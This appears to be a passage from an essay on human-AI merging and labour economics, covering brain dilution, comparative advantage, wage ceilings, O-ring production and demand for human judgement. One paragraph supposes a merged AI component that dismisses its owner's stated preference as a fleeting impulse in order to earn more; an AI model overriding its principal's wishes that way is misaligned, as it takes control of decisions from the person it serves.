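The inventor Ray Kurzweil does not object to biology making up only a tiny share of intelligence. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, expects most of our civilisation's intelligence to be nonbiological and, by the end of this century, trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. He thinks civilisation will "remain human" because the nonbiological forms will derive from biological design. He is still working towards this at 78, and in September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants to reach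 the brain with nanoparticles inhaled through the nose and is still experimenting on mice. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports him saying that external devices such as smartphones slow down our access to AI.

The brain's share of a merged mind's computation can become tiny without any competition. If the brain and the AI part start with equal amounts of computation, and the AI part doubles every year while the brain stays the same, the brain's share after *t* years is 1 / (1 + 2<sup>*t*</sup>).

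| Years | AI part (brain = 1) | Brain's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% |

Kurzweil is right that a small biological percentage is not, by itself, evidence of loss. If a woman alone on an island merged her mind with a growing computer, the biological share would fall to 0.1% in ten years, just as it would for a trader in London. About 80 doublings would increase the computer's capacity by a factor of a trillion trillion, the scale Kurzweil has in mind.

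Dilution even makes the brain easier to afford. In Moravec's market, the human paid about a thousand times as much rent as the AI. But if the cost of keeping a brain is fixed while everything else grows, a rival without one saves a shrinking share of the budget. Suppose the brain takes up 0.1% of a merged mind's budget after ten years and half as much each year after that. The rival's savings from year ten onward then add up to only about 0.2% of a year's budget. Kurzweil makes a similar point about people who refuse enhancement. He expects superhuman intelligences to look like "transcendent servants" to them, and to serve them with a trivial portion of the available intellect, which could still be a large amount if the total is vast.

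His reason for calling all this human is its descent from biological design, but that would also cover an AI that has never been connected to anybody, so nobody would need to merge. For merging to matter, the AI part has to belong to a particular person in some stronger sense. *Merging with AI*, a page on the fan site MuskWiki, says that Musk treats experience as information, so a digital layer extends the self and the real loss would be losing one's memories. Someone who shares that view need not worry about having only 0.1% of her mind in her skull, but someone who doesn't will think that she has acquired a very powerful assistant, and will want to know whether she or the assistant is in charge.

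### Competition after everyone has merged

The 2017 reply to Musk in The Conversation assumes that engineers eventually solve the hardware problems. At first, the brain could then fill gaps in the AI's abilities, as with an airport guard whose implant scans thousands of faces. Changing less than 1% of a picture could make the AI of the time mistake a person for a bicycle, while a human might not make that mistake. A person could also check that the machine's decisions were ethical. But people can't easily check conclusions that rest on more data than any brain can comprehend, and the article puts the pace of technological development at a million times that of the brain. The bicycle example is dated, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If the AI keeps improving and the brain doesn't, the brain will eventually hold the AI back unless it contributes something the AI can't.

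Some advocates expect competition to drive people to merge with AI. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in 2026 that someone you work with will get the implant first, and that "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with" (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). He may well be right that the first colleague to get the implant will have an advantage. But once everyone in the office has the implant, it no longer gives anyone an edge, and people compete on how much they let their AI systems do without them.

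Two hypothetical architects have the same implant and the same AI system, which works a ten-hour day but has to stop whenever it consults its owner. The first architect spends an hour a day answering its questions and gets nine hours of work out of it. The second spends six minutes and gets 9.9 hours, which is 10% more. The first architect breaks even only if her longer answers make each hour of the AI's work 10% more valuable. Dilution doesn't change this. If the AI becomes a thousand times as productive, an hour's wait loses a thousand times as much work, but a 10% improvement is worth a thousand times as much too. However, a 10% improvement gets harder for her to find as the AI improves.

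A better interface would help her. If she spends half of her hour reading the questions and explaining her answers, an interface that removed that half would let the AI work 9.5 hours, against 9.95 for her rival, who would also save time. The rival's lead would fall from 10% to under 5%. The best argument for merger as a defence against selection is that it reduces the time lost by keeping a person involved. How much time it can save depends on how much of the delay comes from the connection rather than the brain.

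Replacing neurons with faster substitutes would shorten the time people need to think. Kurzweil imagines scientists with mostly nonbiological brains who operate a thousand times faster than people do now. An architect with such a brain could answer questions in 3.6 seconds that would now take her an hour. But she would have kept her job by giving up her neurons, so this solution works only for people who would still consider her the same person, or at least human. Replacing neurons may not end the competitive pressure either. In Moravec's scenario, humans have no neurons left and are still tempted to buy parts of their minds from the AIs.

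Advocates can also concede that the brain is slow and argue only that it would set the goals. The AI part could then work as fast as possible towards what the person wanted, and a slow brain would be enough because her basic wishes change slowly. This fits Musk's picture of the mind, which adds a digital layer to the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and drives, and the cortex, which does most of the reasoning. People use the cortex largely to get the food, company and status that the simpler limbic system drives them to seek, and they don't conclude that the limbic system is irrelevant. Similarly, a brain that did 0.1% of a merged mind's computation could still set the goals.

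The comparison is weak in one respect, because the cortex can't leave the body and dies if the body starves, while an AI system could carry on without its owner. Its design or the law would have to keep it serving the architect, and it would also have to identify what she wants. The Conversation raises the problem of how a machine connected to a brain would tell which thoughts to ignore, since people have fleeting impulses and biases that they wouldn't want anyone to act on. If the architect sorts her own thoughts, she is back to spending an hour a day on it. If the AI part sorts them, it decides which of her wishes count. Suppose she likes low brick houses and her clients pay more for towers. A system that dismissed her preference as a fleeting impulse would earn her more money than one that acted on it.

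## Comparative advantage as a reason to keep the brain

An architect who stops her AI system for an hour a day has to improve its work enough to justify the wait. But a slow brain might also be worth keeping for tasks the AI would do better, if doing so frees the AI for more valuable work. The economist David Ricardo made a similar argument about trade in 1817. He argued that Portugal should buy cloth from England even if Portuguese workers could make both cloth and wine with less labour, because their time was better spent on wine, where their advantage was larger.

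In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) applies the principle to AI. He describes a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs him anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. Smith grants that AI may become better than people at every task, but he thinks people could still keep their jobs, because AI needs computing power, which is always finite, and brains don't use any. If using chips for engineering earns more than using them for medicine, it can make sense to leave patients to human doctors even though the AI is the better doctor.

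### A hundred plans or five judgements

Suppose, for example, that one running copy of an AI system can draw up 100 plans in an hour or make 50 judgements about which plan suits a client. In the same time, a person can draw up one plan or make five equally good judgements.

| | Plans per hour | Judgements per hour | Plans given up per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

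Suppose an AI can draw up 100 plans or make 50 judgements in an hour, while a person can draw up one plan or make five judgements. The AI is faster at both jobs, but it gives up two plans for every judgement it makes. The person gives up only a fifth of a plan, so she has the comparative advantage in judgements. If a firm has ten AI-hours a day and needs 50 judgements, the AI working alone spends an hour on them and draws up 900 plans in the other nine. If the person spends an hour making five of the judgements, the AI finishes the rest in 54 minutes and has time for 910 plans. Her hour adds ten plans, although she could have drawn up only one herself.

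The same arithmetic limits her pay. An hour of her work saves the firm six minutes of AI time, so the firm will pay her at most a tenth of the price of an AI-hour for it.

| Price of an AI-hour | Most she can earn per hour | Most she can earn in a 2,000-hour year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $20,000 |
| $10 | $1 | $2,000 |
| $1 | $0.10 | $200 |
| $0.10 | $0.01 | $20 |

She gains by selling a judgement for anything over 0.2 plans, and the firm gains by paying anything under 2. The AI can make judgements too, and the 2 plans it gives up for each one set the price, so if firms compete for her she gets nearly 2. She then earns about ten times as many plans as she could make alone, though ten plans might be worth only a cent.

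Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds the same ceiling in a general model of an economy where computers can do all work, given enough computing power. No wage can exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. Ricardo's principle allows the AI to judge as well as plan. Restrepo points out that even in Ricardo's example, only one of the two countries has to specialise. A country that is large enough makes both goods, and its costs fix their relative price. AI becomes like the large country as computing power grows and the number of people doesn't. If the firm left all its judgements to people, it would have more and more plans but no more judgements to choose between them.

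Restrepo makes an exception for what he calls supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. His examples include crafts, hospitality and design. People may keep some of this work entirely to themselves, but it pays less than the ceiling, because somebody would automate it if it paid more.

### The price of an AI-hour

Everything in the table depends on the first column, and Smith expects the price of an AI-hour to stay high. He argues that as AI becomes more abundant, society gets richer and spends more, which makes the AI's best uses more valuable and its worst uses more wasteful. He concludes that no amount of computing power can make comparative advantage irrelevant. The advantage itself does persist, since a person gives up 0.2 plans per judgement however many copies of the AI are running. But the price of an AI-hour could still fall, because the supply of AI can grow quickly.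 The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, far faster than Portugal could have doubled its workforce.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson expected a growing supply of machines to help workers first and hurt them later. While computers do only the few jobs that suit them best, they make the remaining human work more productive, and wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. If the price of an AI-hour halved every two years, it would drop from $10 to $0.10 in about 13 years, and the person's ceiling would drop from a dollar to a cent. The paper also predicts a population explosion among the machines that makes consumption per mind fall just as quickly. Hanson was nevertheless optimistic about the economy as a whole, which the writer Martin Ford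 finds counterintuitive in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009). Ford quotes him as expecting economic growth to speed up by "an order of magnitude or more" while wages "might well fall below human subsistence levels".

Restrepo's result lies between Smith's and Hanson's. When computing power limits automation, its price in goods falls as more of it becomes available, then levels off above zero. Wages level off above zero along with it, but the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Smith gets slightly more support from the version of the model in which AI also does scientific research. In that version, better technology makes each unit of computing power produce more, and by Restrepo's equations the ceiling on production workers' wages rises too, though their share of income still tends to zero.

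How quickly labour's share of income disappears depends on how fast computing power grows. In Restrepo's model, that share can't exceed the fraction of the world's total computing power needed to replace everyone. If replacing a person takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, at the low end of his range, replacing 8 billion people takes 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. He puts the present capacity of the world's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup>, citing an estimate for early 2023. If that capacity tripled every year, computers would match all human brains in about eight years. After another eight years, labour's share could be at most about 0.02%.

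*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a commentary on Restrepo's paper, gives reasons to doubt that computing power will keep growing exponentially. Microprocessors became 52% faster each year from 1994 to 2003, but only 4% faster from 2015 to 2018. The parallel chips that AI uses have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. The commentary also cites an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people will make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. Slower growth in computing power would delay the fall in wages, and if growth stopped, people could keep whatever work they still had.

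When Smith reposts *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he says he never claimed that people would certainly keep good jobs, only that they might if something limits AI but not people. He now favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. Comparative advantage then protects people's wages only while a law or a shortage of chips keeps AI expensive, so it is no longer an alternative to collective restraint.

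### Ten plans and a loaf of bread

In the example, a wage of a cent an hour always buys ten plans, so if bread and housing became as cheap as plans, the person would live as well as before. Restrepo turns this into a proof. A small group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what such workers produced before AI existed. If the economy is efficient, moving them can't increase total output, so they must already contribute at least that much where they are. Competitive firms pay workers what they contribute, so total wages can't be lower than they were before AI.

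The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone that needs fields and fuel has to bid for them against the owners of AI, and Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails. The proof also compares the AI economy with one that has no automation at all. Thompson and colleagues think it unclear whether workers would gain by moving to full automation from today's partial automation. They add that if the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics, wages might not match what workers contribute anyway.

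Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that a fixed supply of land could push wages down. In his model, output is *AL<sup>a</sup>K<sup>b</sup>W<sup>c</sup>*, where *A* is technology, *L* labour, *K* capital, *W* land, and the three exponents add up to 1. AI that can do any job counts as labour. If AI multiplies both labour and capital by *n*, while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by *n*<sup>−*c*</sup>. With an illustrative *c* of 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages and a billionfold expansion cuts them to about an eighth. Technology would have to double to offset the first fall and improve eightfold to offset the second.

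Barnett thinks that technology may well win this race for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, competition for land becomes the stronger influence on wages, as it was for most of history. Without AI, wages that fell below subsistence would eventually recover, because starvation would make labour scarce. With AI, wages could fall to the cost of running the AI, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He says these are guesses, but his point about comparative advantage doesn't depend on them. Two parties with different comparative advantages gain by trading, but the weaker one's gains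 may not be enough to live on.

Horses are the usual counterexample. Smith concedes that their comparative advantage in pulling things didn't save them from the car, because stables took up valuable city land and horses took up people's time. We still keep some horses for entertainment, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes, but far fewer than before. Smith expects governments to treat people better than horses and to limit or tax AI before anyone starves.

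People can also live on income other than wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse while living standards rise sharply, partly because people will have income from investments. That offers little reassurance to someone who owns no investments. The three also run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in their forecast being true.

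### Ants, clients and briefings

The example so far has assumed that the person can start work without anyone explaining anything to her. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues that his model relies on simplifying assumptions that break down when AI is strong enough. One of these seems to be that communication takes no time or effort. Before the person can judge which plan suits a client, the AI has to tell her about the client and the plans, and afterwards it has to interpret her answer.

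If briefing her takes *b* hours of AI time for each hour she works, her hour can be worth at most (0.1 − *b*) times the price of an AI-hour. A three-minute briefing halves that maximum, and if the briefing takes more than six minutes, nobody consults her. The price of an AI-hour doesn't affect this six-minute limit, because the firm uses AI time to brief her and saves AI time by employing her. A shortage of chips or a cap on data centres would raise her wage if she needed no briefing, but it can't get her hired if the briefing takes seven minutes.

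Grace (2023) gives the best-known discussion of this problem, in response to the claim that AI won't trade with us because "we don't trade with ants". She thinks ants would be worth hiring. A colony of a million could live on about $3 of food a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. Ants could also inspect pipes and chase away other insects. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it.

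Grace is hopeful because AI systems will be able to talk to us. She thinks we could trade with them even if we couldn't understand most of their ideas, since even a deal as simple as asking ants to move so that we don't have to kill them would help both sides. She admits that we might eventually have less to offer AI than ants could offer us. But communication must also be quick enough to make trade worthwhile, and simple services need much less of it than judgements do. "Clean this floor" takes a second to say, while a useful opinion on whether a client should sell her company may take an hour of background. The person has the best chance of being worth consulting if she already knows that background. If she has worked with the client for twenty years, the AI has less to explain and may learn something from her.

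The cost of handing work between people and machines currently protects many jobs. According to *The task is not the job*, a firm often can't tell in advance which parts of a customer's problem suit a machine, and constant handoffs are expensive, so it can be better for one accountant to handle the whole case. Once AI can do most of the case, the cost of handoffs becomes a reason to let it do the rest. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models how this could happen. The gain from automating a step depends on whether AI can do the adjacent steps in the same block of work, so a firm may wait until AI is good enough and then automate a whole chain at once. A person in the middle of a chain is especially at risk because replacing her removes two handoffs, one to her and one back. Even if she does her step better than the AI, the firm may save more on handoffs than it loses in quality.

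### When every step must succeed

Comparative advantage alone gives the person very little, because the AI can do exactly what she does. She is in a much stronger position if the AI can't do her step and the whole job fails without it. The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of production in his 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a drummer who spoils a whole performance by being only mostly on the beat.

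Suppose a project has ten steps and is worth $1,000 if all of them succeed. A person who does each step with 90% reliability completes 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, of her projects. If machines take over nine steps at 99% reliability and she keeps one, the success rate rises to 82%. When she did everything, raising her reliability on that one step from 90% to 95% would have added $19 to a project's average value. With machines doing the rest, the same improvement adds $46, because fewer projects fail for other reasons. The economist David Autor, whom *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, concludes from Kremer's model that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

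She may also get better at her step, since she has more time for it. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines haven't taken, and output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can think harder about strategy. He connects this with a remark that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made in May 2026, "If you automate 90 percent of the job, then everyone does the 10 percent." Gans adds that this works out well for lawyers only if better and cheaper service attracts enough new clients. Otherwise there will be fewer lawyers, each spending all their working time on the last 10%.

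The O-ring argument contradicts the advantage premise, because a merged mind that deferred on the last step would do worse than one that didn't. It stops protecting the person once the AI becomes as reliable as she is:

| AI's reliability on the last step | Value she adds per project at 90% reliability |
|---|---|
| 0% | $822 |
| 85% | $46 |
| 90% | $0 |
| 95% | −$46 |

The multiplication that made her valuable now makes her a liability, because with the other nine steps almost perfect, most failures are hers. Comparative advantage can't make up for this. In the earlier example, each judgement she made saved the AI 72 seconds, worth 20 cents at $10 an hour. A firm that let her do the last step to save that 20 cents would lose $46 if the AI was 95% reliable. Smith's human doctor can keep her job when she is slower than the AI, but if her mistakes can kill patients, the hospital has to consider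 those as well as her speed.

Smith himself says the protection could end suddenly, citing a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Human work remains highly valuable as long as a few tasks need it. When AI takes over the last of these tasks, people go from being essential to AI to being a poor substitute for it, and wages collapse, though not to zero. In Restrepo's model this happens to each skill separately, with workers moving to their remaining tasks until AI takes over the last one. If a newly discovered method makes that task automatable and computing power is plentiful, their wages drop at once to the cost of the computing power that replaces them. If the method already exists and computing power is the constraint, wages move gradually to the same ceiling.

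People can lose bargaining power before that. Gans notes that once full automation becomes credible, the firm has an alternative to its last human worker, even while her work is becoming more valuable. Her high value also gives engineers a reason to replace her and attracts investment that could help them do it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which AI improves with data. When tasks in the model depend on one another, capital flows towards those with the least data. If one of the model's assumptions holds, the whole economy is eventually automated, whatever data it starts with.

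A human step can also disappear even if no machine learns to do it. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers per bank branch, but they also made branches cheaper, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers for a quarter of a century. Then, as *How to AI?* recounts, mobile banking helped make branches less necessary. The tellers' remaining work, dealing with customers in person, lost value because fewer customers came in.

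None of this implies that wages will collapse to a cent an hour in the next few years. In the most extreme scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would.

### A brain that is already paid for

A worker needs a wage that covers her food and rent, and she may go hungry if an hour of her work is worth only a dollar. A brain in a merged mind is in a better position, because a merged person who owns her AI part can live on what the two earn together. Her brain needs food and sleep whether or not she uses it for work, so those needs give her no reason to leave it idle. She also can't hire it out to another firm while the rest of her mind works without it. Using it for work therefore takes little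 from her except free time, and doing so is worthwhile whenever it saves more AI time than briefing the brain takes.

Comparative advantage is a reason to use a brain that one already has. It doesn't help a merged mind compete with an AI that never had one, since the AI still doesn't have to pay for food and rent, though these become a smaller part of the merged mind's budget as its AI part grows. It also doesn't make the brain's contribution large. If the person works eight hours a day beside one AI instance that runs around the clock, her judgements are worth 0.8 AI-hours, or about 3% of what the pair produce. Beside a thousand instances, they are worth about 0.003%. Her share falls only because the AI part produces more, so she isn't quite vestigial, but taking a year off would barely change her income. Restrepo takes the title of his paper from the same thought about the whole workforce.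 In the world he describes, "we would not be missed" if half of us stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse.

Delay is a bigger problem, which the AI-hour example ignores by only counting plans and judgements at the end of the day. Suppose a client needs one plan and one judgement on it. The AI takes 36 seconds to draw up the plan and 72 seconds to judge it, so the client has an answer in under two minutes. If the person makes the judgement, it takes her 12 minutes, and the client waits almost eleven minutes longer. Using the person saves the merged mind 72 seconds of AI time, worth 20 cents at $10 an hour and a fifth of a cent at $0.10. If the client would pay more than that to have the answer eleven minutes sooner, it is better to leave the judgement to the AI, even if briefing the person costs nothing. As AI gets cheaper, this saving shrinks, so even a slight preference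 for a faster answer becomes enough to exclude her.

An independent worker causes the same delay, but her client can send her the jobs that aren't urgent and give the rest to an AI. A merged person who wants a say in everything her AI part does slows down all of it. She can avoid this by setting rules in advance, like the investor who chooses her risks each morning. But if the AI could have written equally good rules in a tenth of the time, a morning she spends on them saves only a tenth of a morning of AI time. Her work is worth more than that only if the AI would have got something in the rules wrong.

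## Why people may want human judgement

The client in that example doesn't care whether a person or a machine makes the judgement, but other clients do. Someone on trial may want a person to decide her case, even if an AI system would reach the right verdict more often. Susskind distinguishes the outcome of a task from the process of doing it in *What will remain for people to do*. People may simply prefer a human process, or believe that a person ought to do the task. Either attitude counts against the advantage premise, because a merged mind that deferred completely to its AI part would have less to sell.

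Voters sometimes insist on human decisions even when the results are worse. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human decisions and found far fewer defective pipes, according to the legal scholar Huq (2020) in *A Right to a Human Decision*.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

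In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judges on grounds that don't depend on accuracy. They expect the usual defence, that humans catch mistakes a machine would miss, to weaken as machines improve. They argue instead that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be exposed to decisions of the same kind. They call this role-reversibility, and would accept robot judges once there are robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror who votes to convict a stranger of theft knows that she could be on trial herself one day, with strangers judging her.

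A merged judge is a hard case for this theory. She could stand trial, but the theory also requires her awareness of that possibility to affect her judgement. If she defers to her AI component, the decision comes from a part that has nothing to fear rather than the part that could go to prison. Her biological brain would have to do the judging, so if people care about role-reversibility, it protects the brain's work as well as the judge's job.

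A sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle. *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. If its purpose is to stop judges from looking down on defendants, for instance, an AI that treated everyone alike might do better than a magistrate who has never been poor. This is a good reply to a claim about what justice requires, but it is less likely to persuade a defendant who wants a human judge anyway.

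*The right to human decision* notes that many governments have endorsed such a right in their AI guidelines. Huq examines the arguments for it and rejects them. He takes seriously the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official found the error. But Huq considers how human review affects all cases, including those where the machine was right. He cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate by overriding risk scores. He also points out that differences between federal judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled, after the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. The sentencing example is weaker evidence than the probation studies, because judges can disagree more without making more mistakes.

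Huq also doubts that dignity requires a human judge, since a hurried official who dislikes the applicant can be more humiliating than an impersonal machine. The hope of mercy can't support a right to a human judge, because nobody is entitled to mercy. The remaining reason for wanting one may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" about how people deal with the state, and our children may not share it. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise suggests that public preferences for human decisions may fade over time. Huq would rather give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

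His argument weakens the demand position less than it might seem to. An aesthetic preference may be too weak to support a legal right, but it is enough to support a market, as it does for paintings, and it can also win votes. The prediction about our children is a more serious problem for the demand position, because a market for human judgement would disappear along with the preference.

### Someone to blame

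A surgeon can lose her licence over a bad decision, and a negligent engineer can go to prison. This gives them a reason to be careful and the people they harm someone to confront. An AI system has no licence or freedom that it would mind losing. The company that runs it can pay damages, probably more than any surgeon could, so a patient who only wants compensation might prefer the company. The demand for a responsible person comes from patients who want whoever makes the decision to have something to lose.

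People can charge for taking the blame, and the price has little to do with their judgement. Suppose an AI system drafts contracts, one in 1,000 has a serious mistake, and each mistake costs the lawyer who signed the contract $100,000. If she signs without reading, she loses an average of $100 per contract. An hour's reading would catch half the mistakes and save her an average of $50, so she reads if her time is worth $40 an hour.

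Then the AI improves, and only one contract in 10,000 has a mistake. Signing without reading now costs her $10 on average. Reading would save her $5 of that and still take an hour, so she stops. Her clients still have someone to blame, and she can charge a little over $10 for that, but she has become vestigial. A penalty of $1 million would make reading worthwhile again, though fewer lawyers would take the work. A person can therefore stay in a merged mind because she is responsible for what it does, long after that responsibility has stopped giving her a reason to think.

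### Care, teaching and friendship

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them, including nursing, teaching, therapy and childcare. He points out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that humans are naturally scarce. A company can run another copy of a program that gives comforting advice, but a friend who spends the evening with someone can't spend it elsewhere, which is part of why the visit means something. A condolence letter that the friend's AI agent wrote and sent without her would mean much less, even if it were better written.

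Imas opens with the example of Starbucks, which could have automated more of its coffee-making, and tried to, but then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas per shop. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and "the return of great seats" with persuading customers to stay, though a robot café could also offer ceramic cups and great seats.

Wanting a person's company is different from wanting her judgement. A patient may want the AI's diagnosis and a nurse to sit with him while he hears it. Keeping a frightened man company takes attention and tact, so the nurse's brain still does something valuable, but it no longer decides the treatment. In friendship, company and judgement are harder to separate. A friend's opinion of someone's new boyfriend is worth hearing because it is hers, and it would be a kind of fraud for her to present an AI's opinion as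 her own.

These jobs might also go to different people from those who do well now. Asterisk's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* suggests that people would get relational jobs through relationships, so connections would matter more than knowledge. Lonely people would then be at a disadvantage at work as well as socially.

### Sport and handmade goods

After losing to the IBM computer Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov wondered whether anyone would still sponsor or watch human chess. He hoped that teams of people and machines would give the game a future. Today, as Susskind notes, it isn't clear that the human adds anything to such a team, yet ordinary chess has become more popular than it had been for decades. People enjoy seeing what a human mind can do, and they judge it against other humans. The example suggests that there is demand for human thought, but this demand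 wouldn't help merged minds, because audiences pay to watch people play without computers.

Handmade goods appeal to people partly because they are rare. Imas mentions expensive Armani suits, which still involve a lot of human work though machines could reproduce their look. Buyers want them partly because other people want them and can't have them, and experiments by Imas and his colleagues support this. The suit is a positional good, meaning that it is worth more to its owner when others have less of it. People can eat only so much bread, but the wish to be ahead of the neighbours is harder to satisfy because the neighbours also get richer.

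In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) call jobs "nostalgic" when employers hire people merely for being human, although machines would do the work better and more cheaply. Some people might want such a job for its structure and purpose even if it paid nothing, but they would then need another source of income.

### How spending can shift towards people

If buyers insist on a person, her wage is no longer limited by the cost of the computing power that could do the same task. She may earn more as machines improve. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were in farming, and now fewer than 2% are, although Americans eat more than they did. Farming became so productive that food took up less of people's income, and they spent the difference on other things. Imas expects AI to make everything a machine can produce take up less of people's income in the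 same way, leaving them more to spend on other things.

Two effects drive the shift. As people get richer, they want different things and spend a smaller share of their budget on goods that machines can make cheaply. Human services also become more expensive relative to machine-made goods, because nursing, for example, still takes as much time as it used to. Economists call the second effect Baumol's cost disease. Imas cites a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which attributes over three quarters of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices.

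Suppose a household spends $1,000 a week. It buys 700 factory goods at $1 each and 15 hours of other people's time at $20 an hour, for lessons, care and concerts. Making the goods takes another 28 hours of human work at the same wage. Then AI takes over the factories and the price of a good falls to a cent. The table shows two possible results.

| | Factory goods | Price of each | Hours of people's time | Share of spending on people's time |
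|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 700 | $1.00 | 15 | 30% |
| Spending shifts to people | 14,000 | $0.01 | 43 | 86% |
| Machines offer tempting new goods | 90,000 | $0.01 | 5 | 10% |

In the second row, the household buys twenty times as many goods for $140 and spends the other $860 on people. The former factory workers supply the 28 extra hours. People still earn $860 in total, counting their earlier factory wages, but if each good or hour counts as one task, people now do only 0.3% of the tasks. If a merged person sold some of those hours, their biological part could account for a tiny share of their computation but a large share of the value.

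The mechanism depends on how many more goods the household wants. Because the price has fallen to a hundredth, the household spends less on goods only if it buys fewer than a hundred times as many. In the third row it buys about 129 times as many, and the demand for human work collapses.

In a comment on Imas's essay, the economist Philip Trammell suggests that new products may draw spending away from human services even as people get richer. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages, and we are hundreds of times richer than people were then. Yet the share we spend on human performers is close to zero, presumably because inventors have given us other things to buy. AI will speed up invention, so what billionaires buy today is a poor guide to what everyone will buy when they are that rich.

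Imas replies that most households chose the machine-made chair over the carpenter's because they were still short of money, and that people may again prefer human work once basic goods are cheap enough. Relational industries already employ nearly 50 million Americans, but most patients have never had the option of a robot nurse, so the number can't be used to estimate how many would turn one down. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and argues only that it won't fall to zero.

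### The buyers and their tastes

People who sell services need customers who can pay. In the household example, $140 of the weekly spending goes to the owners of the machines. A household with no share in the machines and no benefits can keep buying what the machines produce only if the owners spend money on people. Households in this position can sell each other services such as piano lessons, but as a group they gain no extra money to buy goods such as bread.

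Demand for human work also depends on customers having human tastes. Suppose the only people who cared about human work were those who kept control of their decisions, and their share of wealth fell to 1%, as in the earlier growth example. Human work could then attract at most 1% of spending, even if those people bought nothing else. Moravec's future has room for only a few people selling human-flavoured art, which makes sense in a market where most of the other minds have never been human.

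Bostrom doubts that human tastes will last by themselves. If a few people in each generation lose these tastes, or have descendants without them, the tastes will slowly die out unless an equal number of people acquire them. He also describes a free-rider problem. A million people may all want a world that still has hobbyists, but each knows that her own money makes almost no difference, so she spends it on something else and the hobbyists disappear.

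Extravagant display may not last either. Bostrom accepts that it often has a use. A peacock's tail is such a burden that only a healthy bird can carry one, which makes it a sign of health that is hard to fake. Dancing, poetry and expensive clothes may work in the same way for people. But a bank deciding on a loan would rather see the customer's statements than his Rolex. In future, Bostrom suggests, an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify that it has a particular quality, which could take much less effort than proving it by writing poetry. Some displays would be no loss, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, where chiefs competed by destroying their wealth.

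If he is right, activities that people pay for because of what they prove are at risk. A fan who watches chess for the beauty of the play has no use for a certificate of the player's intelligence. But if people find their skills worth having because they can display them, inspection could leave her fewer human players to watch.

Buyers may get a human verdict without much human judgement. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a Nevada plan for an AI system to analyse the transcripts and evidence in unemployment-benefit cases and recommend a ruling, which a human referee reviews and signs. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagrees, she must revise the document, and the department investigates the discrepancy. Agreeing is therefore much easier, and five minutes gives her very little time to find a reason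 to disagree.

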